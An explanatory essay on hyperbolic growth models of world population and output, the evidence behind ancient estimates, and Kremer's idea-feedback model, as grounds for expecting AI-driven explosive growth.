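# Hyperbolic long-run growth models as grounds for expecting transformative AI

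## The argument from long-run growth and the equation behind it

In hyperbolic growth models, world population or output grows at a percentage rate that rises with its size. Economists and forecasters have fitted such models to estimates reaching back thousands of years, and the fitted curves go to infinity at a date not far from the present. Although nobody expects an infinite economy, several writers have argued that the pattern gives grounds for expecting *transformative AI*, meaning artificial intelligence that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Their argument starts from population and output since the Stone Age, rather than from the progress of computers as most AI forecasts do, and AI comes into it only near the end.

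The models usually track *gross world product* (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for prices. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) put GWP at $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars, twice its level in 2000. GWP's *doubling time* over that period was therefore 19 years. Doubling time stays constant under *exponential growth*, whereas under *hyperbolic growth*, sometimes called superexponential, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

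In outline the argument has five steps:

1. World growth has accelerated over millennia. Early doublings of output probably took thousands of years, and recent ones have taken about two decades.
2. A feedback explains the acceleration. More people produced more ideas, ideas raised output, and output supported more people.
3. Falling birth rates interrupted the feedback from the late nineteenth century, when richer societies stopped turning extra output into extra people.
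4. AI that could replace human workers and researchers would restore the feedback, because extra output could then pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.
5. Forecasters should therefore not presume that the world economy will go on growing at 2–3% a year.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) follows nearly this order. Tom Davidson wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He defined *explosive growth* as GWP growth above 30% a year and judged its arrival by 2100 plausible but far from certain.

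The 30% threshold is close to Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI. Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, defined it as AI that drives GWP growth to about 20–30% a year. Under this definition, anyone confident that GWP will grow at 3% a year until 2100 must also be confident that transformative AI will not come before then. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, had earlier defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. That definition is less closely tied to GWP growth, since a technology could remake society while measured output lagged behind.

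The conclusion comes in a weak and a strong form. The weak form concerns the burden of proof. Growth rates have changed enormously before, so a forecast of another change does not deserve special suspicion. Davidson calls this the "ignorance story", and it requires only that growth accelerated in the past, whatever the cause. The strong form is that growth will explode once AI can do most human work. It requires that the feedback was real and that AI can restore it. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky thought that if better data destroyed the smooth accelerating pattern, his arguments would be somewhat weaker but his conclusions would still look about right. His reason was that growth theory separately supports expecting an explosion from full automation.

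### Who has used it, and for what

People who argue from long-run growth do not all use the same curve. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson described history as a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the last, and asked when the next might begin. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, argued in 2001 that technology improves at an accelerating pace, with new technologies taking over as old ones reach their limits. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, forecast in 2018 that world output would double within four years before it first doubled within a single year, and he and Yudkowsky later debated that forecast at length. Roodman fitted a hyperbolic curve with random shocks to twelve thousand years of GWP. Karnofsky has used the long-run record mainly to argue that predictions of transformative AI need not meet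 a very high standard of proof just because they break with steady growth. Davidson tested the whole argument against economists' models of growth.

### The expectation it challenges

Most long-range forecasts have world growth holding steady or slowing. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), a technical companion to his essay, Roodman explains the reasoning, then argues against relying on it alone. Even in the United Nations' high projection, population growth falls from 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. Output per person in the United States has risen by about 1.7% a year since 1820, and countries that have grown faster, such as Japan, were catching up and then slowed. On this reasoning, the two rates add up, and world economic growth converges on roughly 2.5% a year or less.

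Official projections are now lower than that. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published scenarios to 2100 in *OECD global long-run economic scenarios* (Guillemette, 2025). In the baseline, growth in world potential output falls from about 2.9% a year today to 2.1% in the early 2040s and around 1.3% later in the century. At 1.3%, the economy would take 53 years to double.

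A projection like the OECD's should count less against the argument from long-run growth than its detail suggests. The OECD model takes the growth of the working-age population from the United Nations and fixes global technical progress at 1% a year, the average for advanced economies over roughly the past three decades. Neither rate depends on the size of the economy, so the model could not produce a lasting acceleration. Davidson found that most of the papers he examined that project GWP to 2100 are built the same way. Guillemette also presents the OECD scenarios as illustrations, not predictions.

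The recent record is stronger evidence. Output per person in the richest economies has grown at about 2% a year for some 150 years, and the data are far better than any from before 1800. Davidson gave this record more weight than the ancient one for the near future, but gave the ancient one increasing weight at longer horizons. Economists also rely heavily on the recent record. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average up to 2100, and their mean forecast was 2.1%. However, the organisers had shown them growth rates for 1900–2000 but none from earlier, and had not asked about extreme outcomes.

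Roodman framed the dispute using the distinction between inside and outside views introduced by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. An *inside view* bases a forecast on the particulars of the case, while an *outside view* bases it on how things have usually gone in a wider class of cases. Population projections and catch-up growth belong to the inside view, and a single curve through twelve thousand years of GWP is a radically outside one. The label does little to settle the dispute, because two centuries of steady American growth are also a record one can extrapolate, and the forecast depends on which record one chooses. Roodman made a related concession when he commented on Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (2020), a critique of the hyperbolic account. He advised against treating inside and outside as a strict division, since Hanson's separate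 periods of growth arguably give an outside view as well.

The long record is appealing partly because it seems to protect against what one may call the *era-technology error*, which is forecasting the far future by projecting whichever technology is most prominent at the time. A forecaster in the 1950s who expected atomic power to transform everything by 2000 would have made this error. Neither the estimates of ancient population and output nor the feedback between people and ideas is tied to a particular technology. But the claim that AI could restore the feedback is tied to one, and AI is the most prominent technology today.

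### The equation

Let *y* stand for the size of the economy and *t* for time in years. The hyperbolic model is

dy/dt = s · y^(1+B)

The left side is the amount the economy adds per year. The constant *s* sets the general pace, and *B* is the *scale exponent*, which fixes how strongly growth responds to size. Dividing both sides by *y* gives the percentage growth rate, *g*:

g = s · y^B

If *B* = 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on size, and the economy grows exponentially at the constant rate *s*. If *B* = 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If *B* is between 0 and 1, the growth rate rises with size, but less than proportionally. At *B* = 0.55, Roodman's estimate for GWP since 10,000 BCE, doubling the economy raises its growth rate by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 46%. A negative *B* means growth slows as the economy expands.

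Any value of *B* above 0 sends the curve to infinity at a finite date. Roodman complained that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth was *proportional* to size, that is, whether *B* = 1. Evidence against *B* = 1 may still be consistent with *B* = 0.5, which also predicts a singularity, but at a later date.

The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues first fitted this equation to human population data, in a 1960 paper that projected an infinite population in November 2026. They noticed that the equation rests on an assumption about how people affect one another. Suppose a world growing at 3% a year splits into two equal halves with no contact between them. If growth is exponential, each half keeps growing at 3%. With B = 1, each half grows at only 1.5%, because it no longer benefits from the other's size. Hyperbolic growth therefore requires some interaction that becomes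 more productive with scale, such as copying inventions.

The equation has an exact solution. Moving the *y* terms to one side gives y^−(1+B) dy = s dt. Integrating from a starting size y₀ at time zero gives y^−B = y₀^−B − sBt, and therefore

y = (y₀^−B − sBt)^(−1/B)

As time passes, the expression in brackets shrinks. It reaches zero when t = y₀^−B / (sB), and because its exponent is negative, *y* becomes infinite at that moment, the *singularity date*. The formula simplifies further. The growth rate at the start is g = s · y₀^B, so y₀^−B / s is just 1/g, and

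time left to the singularity date = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

Neither the size of the economy nor the units of measurement appear in this rule.

### What the rule implies at today's growth rate

The International Monetary Fund put world growth at 3.5% for 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026). At a round 3%, the time left is 1/0.03, or about 33 years, if B = 1, and 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years, if B = 0.55.

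Each doubling on the way there takes 2^−B times as long as the one before, which is half as long if B = 1 and about 68% as long if B = 0.55.

| Doubling | Exponential, 3% a year | Hyperbolic, B = 0.55 | Hyperbolic, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 23 years | 19.2 years | 16.7 years |
| Second | 23 years | 13.1 years | 8.3 years |
| Third | 23 years | 9.0 years | 4.2 years |
| Fourth | 23 years | 6.1 years | 2.1 years |
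| All further doublings together | no limit | 13.2 years | 2.1 years |

The curves are hard to tell apart for the first couple of decades. An economy on the B = 1 path doubles in 16.7 years instead of 23, a difference that a run of good or bad decades could hide. The gap later becomes very large. Both hyperbolic columns also fit Christiano's forecast, because a four-year doubling always comes before a one-year doubling on a smooth curve of this kind.

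The rule also explains why so many extrapolations of the ancient record point to this century. Davidson observed that growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. With B = 1, the time left is about 3,333 years at 0.03%, 333 years at 0.3% and 33 years at 3%. The first tenfold rise therefore takes 3,000 years, the second takes 300, and a third, to 30%, would take 30. With B = 0.55, the third would take about 55 years. On either curve, explosive growth of 30% a year arrives after nine-tenths of the time that was left at 3% has passed.

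The rule treats the present growth rate as a point on the curve, but a curve fitted to the entire record may run above present growth and so reach infinity sooner. Also, if the world really followed the equation, the rule would give the same singularity date whenever anyone applied it. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* allows a rough check of this. Its estimates imply a *B* between 0.5 and 0.75, and it puts the singularity about 200 years away for an economy growing at 1%, as the rule does for *B* = 0.5. Growth between about 0 and 500 CE implied a date between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 implied about 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 implied the later twentieth century. These dates cluster more than one might expect from such poor data, but the date implied by growth from 1300 to 1950 has passed. Over the most recent half-century the growth rate fell, which the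 equation does not allow while output is still rising.

### Why the curve becomes a straight line

Graphs of this argument often show twelve thousand years of history lying close to a straight line. Writing t_c for the singularity date and taking logarithms of the solution gives

log y = −(1/B) · log(t_c − t) + a constant

So if the logarithm of size is plotted against the logarithm of the years remaining, a hyperbolic curve becomes a straight line whose slope depends only on *B*. The intervals from 10,000 years before the singularity to 1,000, from 1,000 to 100, and from 100 to 10 are equally wide, and the economy grows by the same factor in each. That factor is 10^(1/B), which is 10 if B = 1 and about 66 if B = 0.55. An exponential curve bends on these axes and is straight only if the time axis is linear instead of logarithmic.

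A good fit on such a graph is informative, but the axes make it look better than it is. Whoever draws the graph must first pick a singularity date, and that choice affects how straight the recent points look. The logarithmic scales also make errors look smaller. Roodman's series rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to about $74 trillion in 2019, a factor of about 46,000, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two moves its point by only about a fifteenth of the graph's height. Roodman remarked that even the agricultural and industrial revolutions shrink to "gentle ripples" on this scale.

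### What to make of the infinity

Physics rules out infinite output, so the equation must fail before the singularity date. On the B = 1 curve, a year before the singularity, the economy would have to double in six months, then in three, then in six weeks. Building a factory or spreading a new technique takes longer than that. The equation treats each improvement as infinitely small and instantly available everywhere, which is a reasonable approximation when doublings take centuries but not when they take weeks. Roodman pointed out that the infinity disappears once a model advances in steps of finite length, although output can still become extremely large. He quoted the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who wrote that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

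Exponential growth cannot last forever either. Karnofsky, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, calculated that 8,200 more years of growth at 2% would require several economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. Both models therefore break down eventually, but the hyperbolic one does so much sooner. A forecaster can use a 2% trend for the coming century because it would break down only millennia later, whereas a hyperbolic curve with 33 or 61 years left breaks down within the forecast period. Robert Solow, whose model of steady growth is standard in economics, made the point as a joke about quantities that exceed "any stated bound before Christmas".

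Roodman responded by drawing conclusions from the curve's direction, not its endpoint. A system that grows faster as it gets larger is unstable and can decline as well as grow. When he added depletable natural resources to his model, the simulated economy surged and then collapsed without becoming infinite.

Whether growth becomes explosive then depends on how large the economy can get before the equation fails. Growth starts from 3%, so reaching 30% requires an economy 10 times its present size if B = 1, and about 66 times if B = 0.55. If the limits that the equation neglects take hold at five times the present size, growth would peak at 15% a year with B = 1 and at about 7% with B = 0.55. Both rates would be unprecedented for the world as a whole, but too low to count as explosive.

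## Where the estimates of ancient population and output come from

Very little of the twelve thousand years of data behind these curves comes from measurement. Most countries held their first modern census in the nineteenth century. For earlier dates, scholars have combined a few ancient counts, such as those from Rome and China, with guesses about how many people a given kind of land and farming could support.

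### Population

Later writers have relied heavily on the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which lists world population at 38 dates from one million BCE to 1990. Kremer took the figures before 10,000 BCE from a 1960 article by the ecologist Edward Deevey, those from 10,000 BCE to 1900 from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), and most later ones from the United Nations.

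Deevey estimated ancient populations by multiplying the area he thought humans inhabited by an assumed density. For 300,000 BCE, 85 million square kilometres at 0.012 people per square kilometre gives about one million people. He put the population at 125,000 in one million BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. Hanson dismissed these numbers as "forty year old speculations" and preferred two newer estimates, but Roodman thought the newer ones might be no more reliable. One was a genetic estimate of the breeding population from which living people descend, which differs from the number of people alive at the time. The other seems to contain an arithmetic error, since it reports half a million people but its stated area and density imply 9.65 million.

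McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. He and Jones were frank about their methods: "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." The economist Timothy Guinnane examined those methods in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), which the *Journal of Economic History* published in 2023. McEvedy and Jones give figures for Burma from 400 BCE, but the only numerical sources they mention are a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871. They had no useful data for Afghanistan, so they gave it half of Iran's population at every date before 1900. They assigned 35% of countries the same growth between 1 and 1000 CE. Guinnane concluded that for most countries the figures before 1500 are "little more than guesses".

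He mainly criticized economists who treat the atlas as evidence about individual countries. A world total could be more reliable than its parts, because an overestimate in one place may offset an underestimate in another. But errors offset each other this way only if they are independent. If someone derives Afghanistan's population from Iran's, any error in Iran's figure carries over to Afghanistan's, and the two errors add up in the total.

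The earliest figures are the weakest. Kremer described the estimates before 200 BCE as based on archaeological and anthropological evidence. Garfinkel, in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, traced those for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Seven of Kremer's dates fall in that period, which covers most of the history of farming. For the time before 10,000 BCE, McEvedy and Jones reasoned partly from the density of present-day gorillas, as Newberry (2023) noted in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*

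### Output per person

The usual income figures come from the economist Angus Maddison, who estimated world output per person at $467 in 1 CE, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500, in 1990 dollars. Roodman built his gross world product series on these estimates. He assumed a subsistence income of $400 a year for 10,000 BCE and earlier, and filled the gaps by assuming that the logarithm of income rose in proportion to the logarithm of population. For example, Kremer's population estimate of 50 million for 1000 BCE is about two-thirds of the way from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 170 million in 1 CE on a logarithmic scale, so Roodman's method puts income two-thirds of the way from $400 to $467, at about $444.

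These nearly flat incomes reflect a theory as well as evidence. In a *Malthusian economy*, extra output leads to population growth, so income per person stays near subsistence. In the standard figures, population rises 106-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1500 CE, while income per person rises by only about 40%. The output series for that period is therefore little more than the population series in other units, so it cannot be used to check the population figures. Interpolation also produces some odd results, such as a fall in Roodman's income per person from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although historians think average incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death. The record is much better for a few places. French income estimates from 1280 onwards, for example, draw on wages and prices in documents such as the accounts for work on Chartres Cathedral.

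De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, instead inferred early incomes from Kremer's population growth rates. He found that from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with $1,165 more output per person, and he applied this relationship to earlier periods. Growth of about 0.055% a year around 1 CE adds $64 to a baseline of roughly $340, which gives $404. In his preferred series he also assumed that new kinds of goods had raised output per person a further fourfold since 1800, which lowers the figure for 1 CE to $109.

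Roodman rejected both of De Long's steps. The first, inferring income per person from population growth, applies a relationship from a period when incomes were rising above subsistence to periods when they were not. Any error in Kremer's population figures also enters De Long's output figures twice, once through the number of people and once through the inferred income.

### How the series depend on one another

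Published estimates of world population for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is not very reassuring because most of the estimates copy or adjust earlier ones. McEvedy and Jones relied heavily on estimates from decades before. According to Newberry, the History Database of the Global Environment (HYDE), which climate modellers use, is almost identical to McEvedy and Jones for dates before the mid-twentieth century. In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999), the growth economist Charles Jones took his population figures from Kremer.

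| Series | Source of ancient population | Source of ancient income |
|---|---|---|
| Kremer | McEvedy and Jones; Deevey before 10,000 BCE | None |
| De Long | Kremer | Inferred from Kremer's population growth |
| Maddison | Largely McEvedy and Jones | His own estimates, from 1 CE |
| HYDE | Largely McEvedy and Jones | None |
| Roodman | McEvedy and Jones; Deevey before 10,000 BCE | Maddison from 1 CE; $400 in 10,000 BCE |

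De Long warned that the close agreement between population series did not make them correct. Kremer gave that agreement more weight. He repeated his analysis on three other series, obtained similar results, and used the discrepancies between the series to gauge the size of the measurement error. Those discrepancies understate the error because the series share copied figures. Specialists who study a single region disagree far more. Guinnane reported that, in the early twentieth century, estimates of the population north of Mexico before European contact ranged from 1.2 million to 18 million, and that later work narrowed the range only to between 1.2 million and 6.1 million.

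HYDE's compilers allow for larger errors. They put the uncertainty at ±1% for 2000, ±5% for 1900, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for 1 CE and ±100% for 10,000 BCE. They do not say how likely the true figure is to fall within these ranges, so the ranges are rough indications, not confidence intervals. Roodman's curve changed only modestly when he shifted the whole series up or down by amounts based on these ranges.

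### The circularity charge

The estimates may be biased as well as subject to random error. If the people who made them already believed that population followed a certain curve, fitting that curve to the estimates may only recover that belief.

Birchenall (2007), in *Population and Technology*, argued that Deevey's estimates show accelerating growth by construction, because Deevey assumed that the area humans occupied and their density both kept rising. Those assumptions guarantee growth but not acceleration, because if area and density each rose at a steady percentage rate, population would too. Growth in Deevey's series speeds up from about 0.0003% a year before 300,000 BCE to 0.0004% afterwards because of the particular areas and densities he assumed, so the acceleration is still not an observation. Birchenall also doubted that density rose as people spread. Evidence from present-day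 foragers suggests that moving into temperate regions lowered it, since tropical forests and grasslands offer more food. Deevey later called his treatment "not very professional".

McEvedy and Jones are open to a similar charge. They defended their population figure for 1 CE, which is about 100 million lower than their figure for 1000 CE, by saying that it fitted better on an "exponentially rising curve". The demographer Jean-Noël Biraben rejected their data because of this kind of reasoning, but he made his own estimates by drawing a curve through published figures and extending it into the past.

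Kremer considered this problem and argued that any bias probably worked against his hypothesis. A random underestimate at one date makes growth up to the next date look too fast, which pairs a small population with rapid growth, the opposite of what he predicted. As for systematic bias, he thought McEvedy and Jones expected population to jump after major inventions and then level off. If they had also filled gaps with exponential curves, this would have hidden hyperbolic growth rather than created it.

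This defence works well for figures interpolated between two reliable ones, but less well for the 1 CE figure. A low number for that year reduces estimated growth over the preceding ten millennia and increases it over the following fifteen centuries, so McEvedy and Jones's choice makes growth appear to accelerate, whatever curve they had in mind.

### How much error the acceleration can bear

Kremer's table lists world population as 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500. Average annual growth over a period is the natural logarithm of the ratio of final to initial population, divided by the number of years. The table below changes only the figure for 1 CE.

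| Population in 1 CE | Annual growth, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Annual growth, 1 to 1500 CE |
|---|---|---|
| 42 million (bottom of HYDE's ±75% band) | 0.024% | 0.154% |
| 170 million (Kremer) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 231 million (36% higher) | 0.041% | 0.041% |
| 255 million (50% higher) | 0.042% | 0.034% |
| 298 million (top of the band) | 0.043% | 0.024% |

In Kremer's figures, growth rises from about 0.04% to 0.06% a year. If the 1 CE figure is 36% too low, there was no acceleration, and if it is 50% too low, growth slowed. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Christiano agreed and added that the real error could easily exceed a factor of 1.5. Maddison otherwise followed McEvedy and Jones closely for this period but tended to use higher figures for Asia in 1 CE, which reduces the acceleration.

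An error in the 10,000 BCE population figure affects the estimated growth rate much less, because it is spread over ten thousand years. Doubling that figure to 8 million lowers average annual growth before 1 CE only from 0.037% to 0.031%. The choice of starting date matters more. From 5000 BCE, when Kremer's table has 5 million people, to 1 CE, growth averaged 0.07% a year. Compared with that rate, growth slowed slightly after 1 CE, even in Kremer's own figures.

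The larger contrasts in growth rates are more reliable. Kremer put population growth between 200,000 and 10,000 BCE at less than 0.00073% a year. Even if population rose a thousandfold over that period, from 10,000 people to 10 million, growth would have averaged only 0.004% a year, about a tenth of the rate in the next ten millennia. Kremer argued, correctly, that the errors in the early growth rates may be large in proportion but must be tiny in absolute terms. The modern acceleration is just as reliable. Population grew by about 0.5% a year from 1500 to 1990, more than eight times the rate from 1 to 1500, and no plausible error in the 1500 figure removes that difference. The estimates are doubtful between the beginning of farming and 1500, the period in which a gradual rise in the growth rate would have been good evidence against a few separate jumps.

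### Genetic and radiocarbon evidence

Genes and archaeological remains offer evidence that does not descend from Deevey or from McEvedy and Jones. Mutations are more common in larger populations, so genetic diversity today holds some information about past numbers. In a simple model, the chance that two randomly chosen copies of a gene differ is

H = 2μN / (1 + 2μN)

where μ is the mutation rate and N is the effective population, roughly the number of people who passed on genes. Birchenall cited an estimate that 73 of every 100 people lived in Africa before farming began. But diversity also builds up with time, so high African diversity could mean an older population and not a larger one.

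Genetic studies also disagree about how farming affected population growth. Gignoux, Henn and Mountain (2011) found that populations grew five times as fast after agriculture began as in earlier expansions of hunter-gatherers. Other studies found that populations began to grow before farming, as Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015) pointed out in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*.

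Zahid and colleagues used radiocarbon dates instead. More people leave behind more datable material, so the number of dates from each period should track population. They collected 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado, converted each into a probability distribution over calendar years, and summed the distributions. Older material is more likely to have decayed or eroded, so they divided the total by a standard curve for such losses. Finally, they fitted an exponential to the period from 13,000 to 6,000 years ago.

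The foraging population of the two American states grew by 0.041% a year. Earlier radiocarbon studies found similar rates in Australia and in European societies that were farming or adopting it. Zahid and colleagues inferred that climate or human biology, rather than how people obtained food, governed long-run growth for most of the past 12,000 years. If they are right, this is a problem for the hyperbolic account. At 0.041% a year, a population grows about 18-fold in 7,000 years. With a scale exponent of 0.55, that increase would have raised the growth rate almost fivefold, but they found a rate that fluctuated around a constant level. Their result covers only two states, but the similar rates elsewhere make it harder to dismiss as local.

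One of their cross-checks adds little evidence. They compared their rate with one from published population estimates and described the two methods as completely independent, but those estimates came from HYDE's compilers and so rest largely on McEvedy and Jones.

Other archaeologists have found that farming did speed up population growth. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) compared radiocarbon dates with the share of children's skeletons in prehistoric cemeteries, which indicates fertility. Both showed faster growth after farming arrived. In southern Japan, *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* dated a considerable shift in growth to about a century after the earliest evidence of rice farming.

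The two sets of findings may be compatible, because the growth did not always last. *Regional population collapse followed initial agriculture booms in mid-Holocene Europe* (Shennan, Downey and colleagues, 2013) found booms followed by busts. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* found that population in the central Mediterranean peaked about 7,500 years ago and then declined for roughly a thousand years. Farming could therefore have raised growth for centuries without changing the average over millennia. Very small changes in births or deaths would be enough to raise growth. Zahid and colleagues calculated that, given the death rates of modern hunter-gatherers, growth of 0.04% a year required 4.11 births per woman, and that 4.15 births would have doubled that rate.

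In a master's thesis, Alex Lintz, who worked with Garfinkel, used radiocarbon data to test Kremer's account. Lintz found a few jumps in population, long periods of stagnation and no clear long-run pattern until the past few hundred years. China's population, for example, seemed to stagnate for thousands of years after farming began. Lintz cautioned that much of the work was rushed.

Christiano doubted that radiocarbon dates can settle the question. If people change how they live and what they make, the amount of datable material each person leaves behind may change too, and a count of dates will then show growth or decline that never happened. The move from foraging to farming is the most important such change here. Researchers can correct for some other biases, such as heavily excavated sites and irregularities in the calibration curve, as *A model of long-term population growth* does for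 western Argentina. But correcting for a change in material per person would require an independent record of population, which would make the radiocarbon dates unnecessary. Garfinkel, replying to Christiano under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, put the chance that the radiocarbon data are almost useless for deciding between hyperbolic growth and separate jumps at about one in three. He thought the other datasets were probably almost useless for this purpose.

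## How more people can mean faster growth: Kremer's model

The data are too poor to show on their own that growth accelerated smoothly from the beginning of farming to the steam engine. The hyperbolic account also relies on a theory of why growth should accelerate, which Kremer put into its standard form. In his model, larger populations produce more inventions and inventions allow larger populations, so each doubling of population takes less time than the last.

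The economists Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon had already argued that a larger population contains more potential inventors. It also has more people to feed, and the benefit of extra inventors outweighs that burden only because ideas differ from land, tools and labour. Economists call ideas *nonrival* because any number of people can use the same one at once. A million farmers can all rotate their crops in the same way, whereas two farmers cannot plough separate fields with the same ox at the same time. Inventing crop rotation takes the same effort whether one village or a whole continent adopts it.

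Because ideas are nonrival, doubling land, labour and tools is enough to double output, so doubling the stock of ideas as well more than doubles output.

### From inventors to hyperbolic growth

Kremer's simplest model makes three assumptions. First, output *Y* depends on technology *A*, population *P* and a fixed amount of land, which he sets to 1 so that it drops out of the equation:

Y = A · P^a

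The exponent *a* is less than 1 because land is scarce. Land accounts for the remaining share of production, 1 − *a*. If *a* = 2/3, doubling the population on the same land raises output by only 59%, so income per person falls by 21%.

Second, the economy is Malthusian. Population grows whenever income per person is above some level *c*, and shrinks whenever it is below. Income per person is Y/P, or A · P^(a−1). Setting this equal to *c* and solving for *P* gives

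P = (A/c)^(1/(1−a))

Population therefore grows 1/(1−a) times as fast as technology. With a = 2/3, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

Third, each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, and each invention improves technology by a given percentage. With *r* standing for research output per person,

growth rate of A = r · P

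Putting the second and third assumptions together gives

growth rate of P = (r / (1−a)) · P

This is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1.

*Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) tested the Malthusian assumption by comparing countries. It found that better technology in preindustrial times led to larger populations but not to significantly higher incomes per person. The population result is more informative, because estimates of ancient incomes partly assume that incomes stayed flat.

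The model applies to groups of people who can learn from one another, not to separate countries. Kremer noted that Belgium is rich despite its small population because it can use technology that others invented. He also considered whether poverty might reduce research per person, in which case adding people to fixed land could slow invention. If land's share of output is one-third, this would happen only if research per person rose faster than the cube of income per person. Over the long run, population grows because technology has improved, so income per person need not fall.

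The feedback can speed up growth forever without producing a singularity, where growth reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman pointed out that this can happen in Ronald Lee's 1988 model, which combines the same two halves of the feedback using different equations.

### The acceleration condition

Kremer's third assumption is the most doubtful. Ten times as many people may not produce ten times as many useful ideas, and a 1% improvement may be harder to find once people have made the easy ones. Charles Jones proposed a more general research equation in 1992, and Kremer adopted it:

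dA/dt = r · P^λ · A^φ

The left side is how much technology improves each year. The exponent λ measures how strongly the rate of new ideas depends on the number of people looking for them. It is below 1 if people duplicate each other's work and above 1 if they gain from specialising and exchanging ideas. The exponent φ measures how much past ideas help or hinder the search for new ones. With constant effort, technology improves by a constant percentage each year if φ = 1, by a constant amount if φ = 0, and by a shrinking amount if φ is negative.

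Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = r · P^λ · A^−(1−φ)

In a Malthusian economy, A = c · P^(1−a), which is the earlier population equation solved for *A*. Substituting this into the last term leaves only powers of *P*. Population growth is then proportional to P^B, where

B = λ − (1−φ)(1−a)

Growth accelerates if *B* is above 0. The *acceleration condition* is therefore

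λ > (1−φ)(1−a)

Suppose population doubles. Research rises by a factor of 2^λ. But the economy can support twice as many people only if technology has improved by a factor of 2^(1−a), and that improvement makes the next percentage gain 2^((1−φ)(1−a)) times as hard to find. Growth accelerates if research rises by more than this difficulty does. A small land share makes acceleration easier because doubling the population then requires less new technology. The required improvement is 26% if land's share is one-third, but only 7% if it is one-tenth.

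In principle, technology could accelerate even if population had no effect on it. With λ = 0, φ = 4 and a land share of one-third, *B* is again 1. Kremer used modern data to rule this out. Doubling the level of technology would then make it grow eight times as fast, and nothing like that happened after the Second World War. He concluded that φ cannot be above 1, at least today.

### Are ideas too hard to find?

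The acceleration condition could also fail because φ is too low. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) compared American productivity growth since 1930 with research effort and found that steady progress took more and more researchers. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the whole economy, the paper estimated that 1 − φ = 3.1 if λ = 1, so φ = −2.1. At that value, each doubling of technology means that a further 1% improvement takes nearly nine times as much research.

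Whether this means that ideas are "harder to find" depends on the definition. An essay published by the OECD gives the example of American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre a year, so the growth rate of yields fell from 1.5% to 1.0% a year. Bloom and colleagues treat the falling growth rate as evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, while others would say that constant absolute gains show the opposite. In Kremer's model, the corn record corresponds to φ = 0, which gives *B* = 2/3 if land's share is one-third. Ideas can therefore get harder to find in Bloom's sense while growth still accelerates.

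How much harder they can get depends on the land share. The table gives *B* for λ = 1.

| φ | Land share 1/3 | Land share 0.3 | Land share 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant percentage gains) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 (constant absolute gains) | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| −2.1 (Bloom and colleagues) | −0.03 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| −3.0 (Roodman's recalculation) | −0.33 | −0.20 | 0.60 |

With Bloom's estimate, the condition just fails at a land share of one-third and just holds at 0.3. But barely meeting the condition is not enough to explain the historical acceleration. Between 1 CE and 1950, world population rose about 15-fold and its growth rate rose about 30-fold, from 0.06% to 1.8% a year. With *B* = 0.07, a 15-fold rise in population would have increased the growth rate by only a fifth, which would be very hard to distinguish from exponential growth.

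Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity* likewise found that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth with more recent data for a key parameter, and that the result depends on the estimation method. Dividing the acceleration condition by λ shows that growth accelerates if (1−φ)/λ is below 1/(1−a), which is 3 for a land share of one-third. Kremer estimated (1−φ)/λ at 0.5, using modern technology growth of 2% a year and population growth of 1%. Bloom and colleagues used the growth of research effort instead of population and estimated it at 3.1, just above the threshold.

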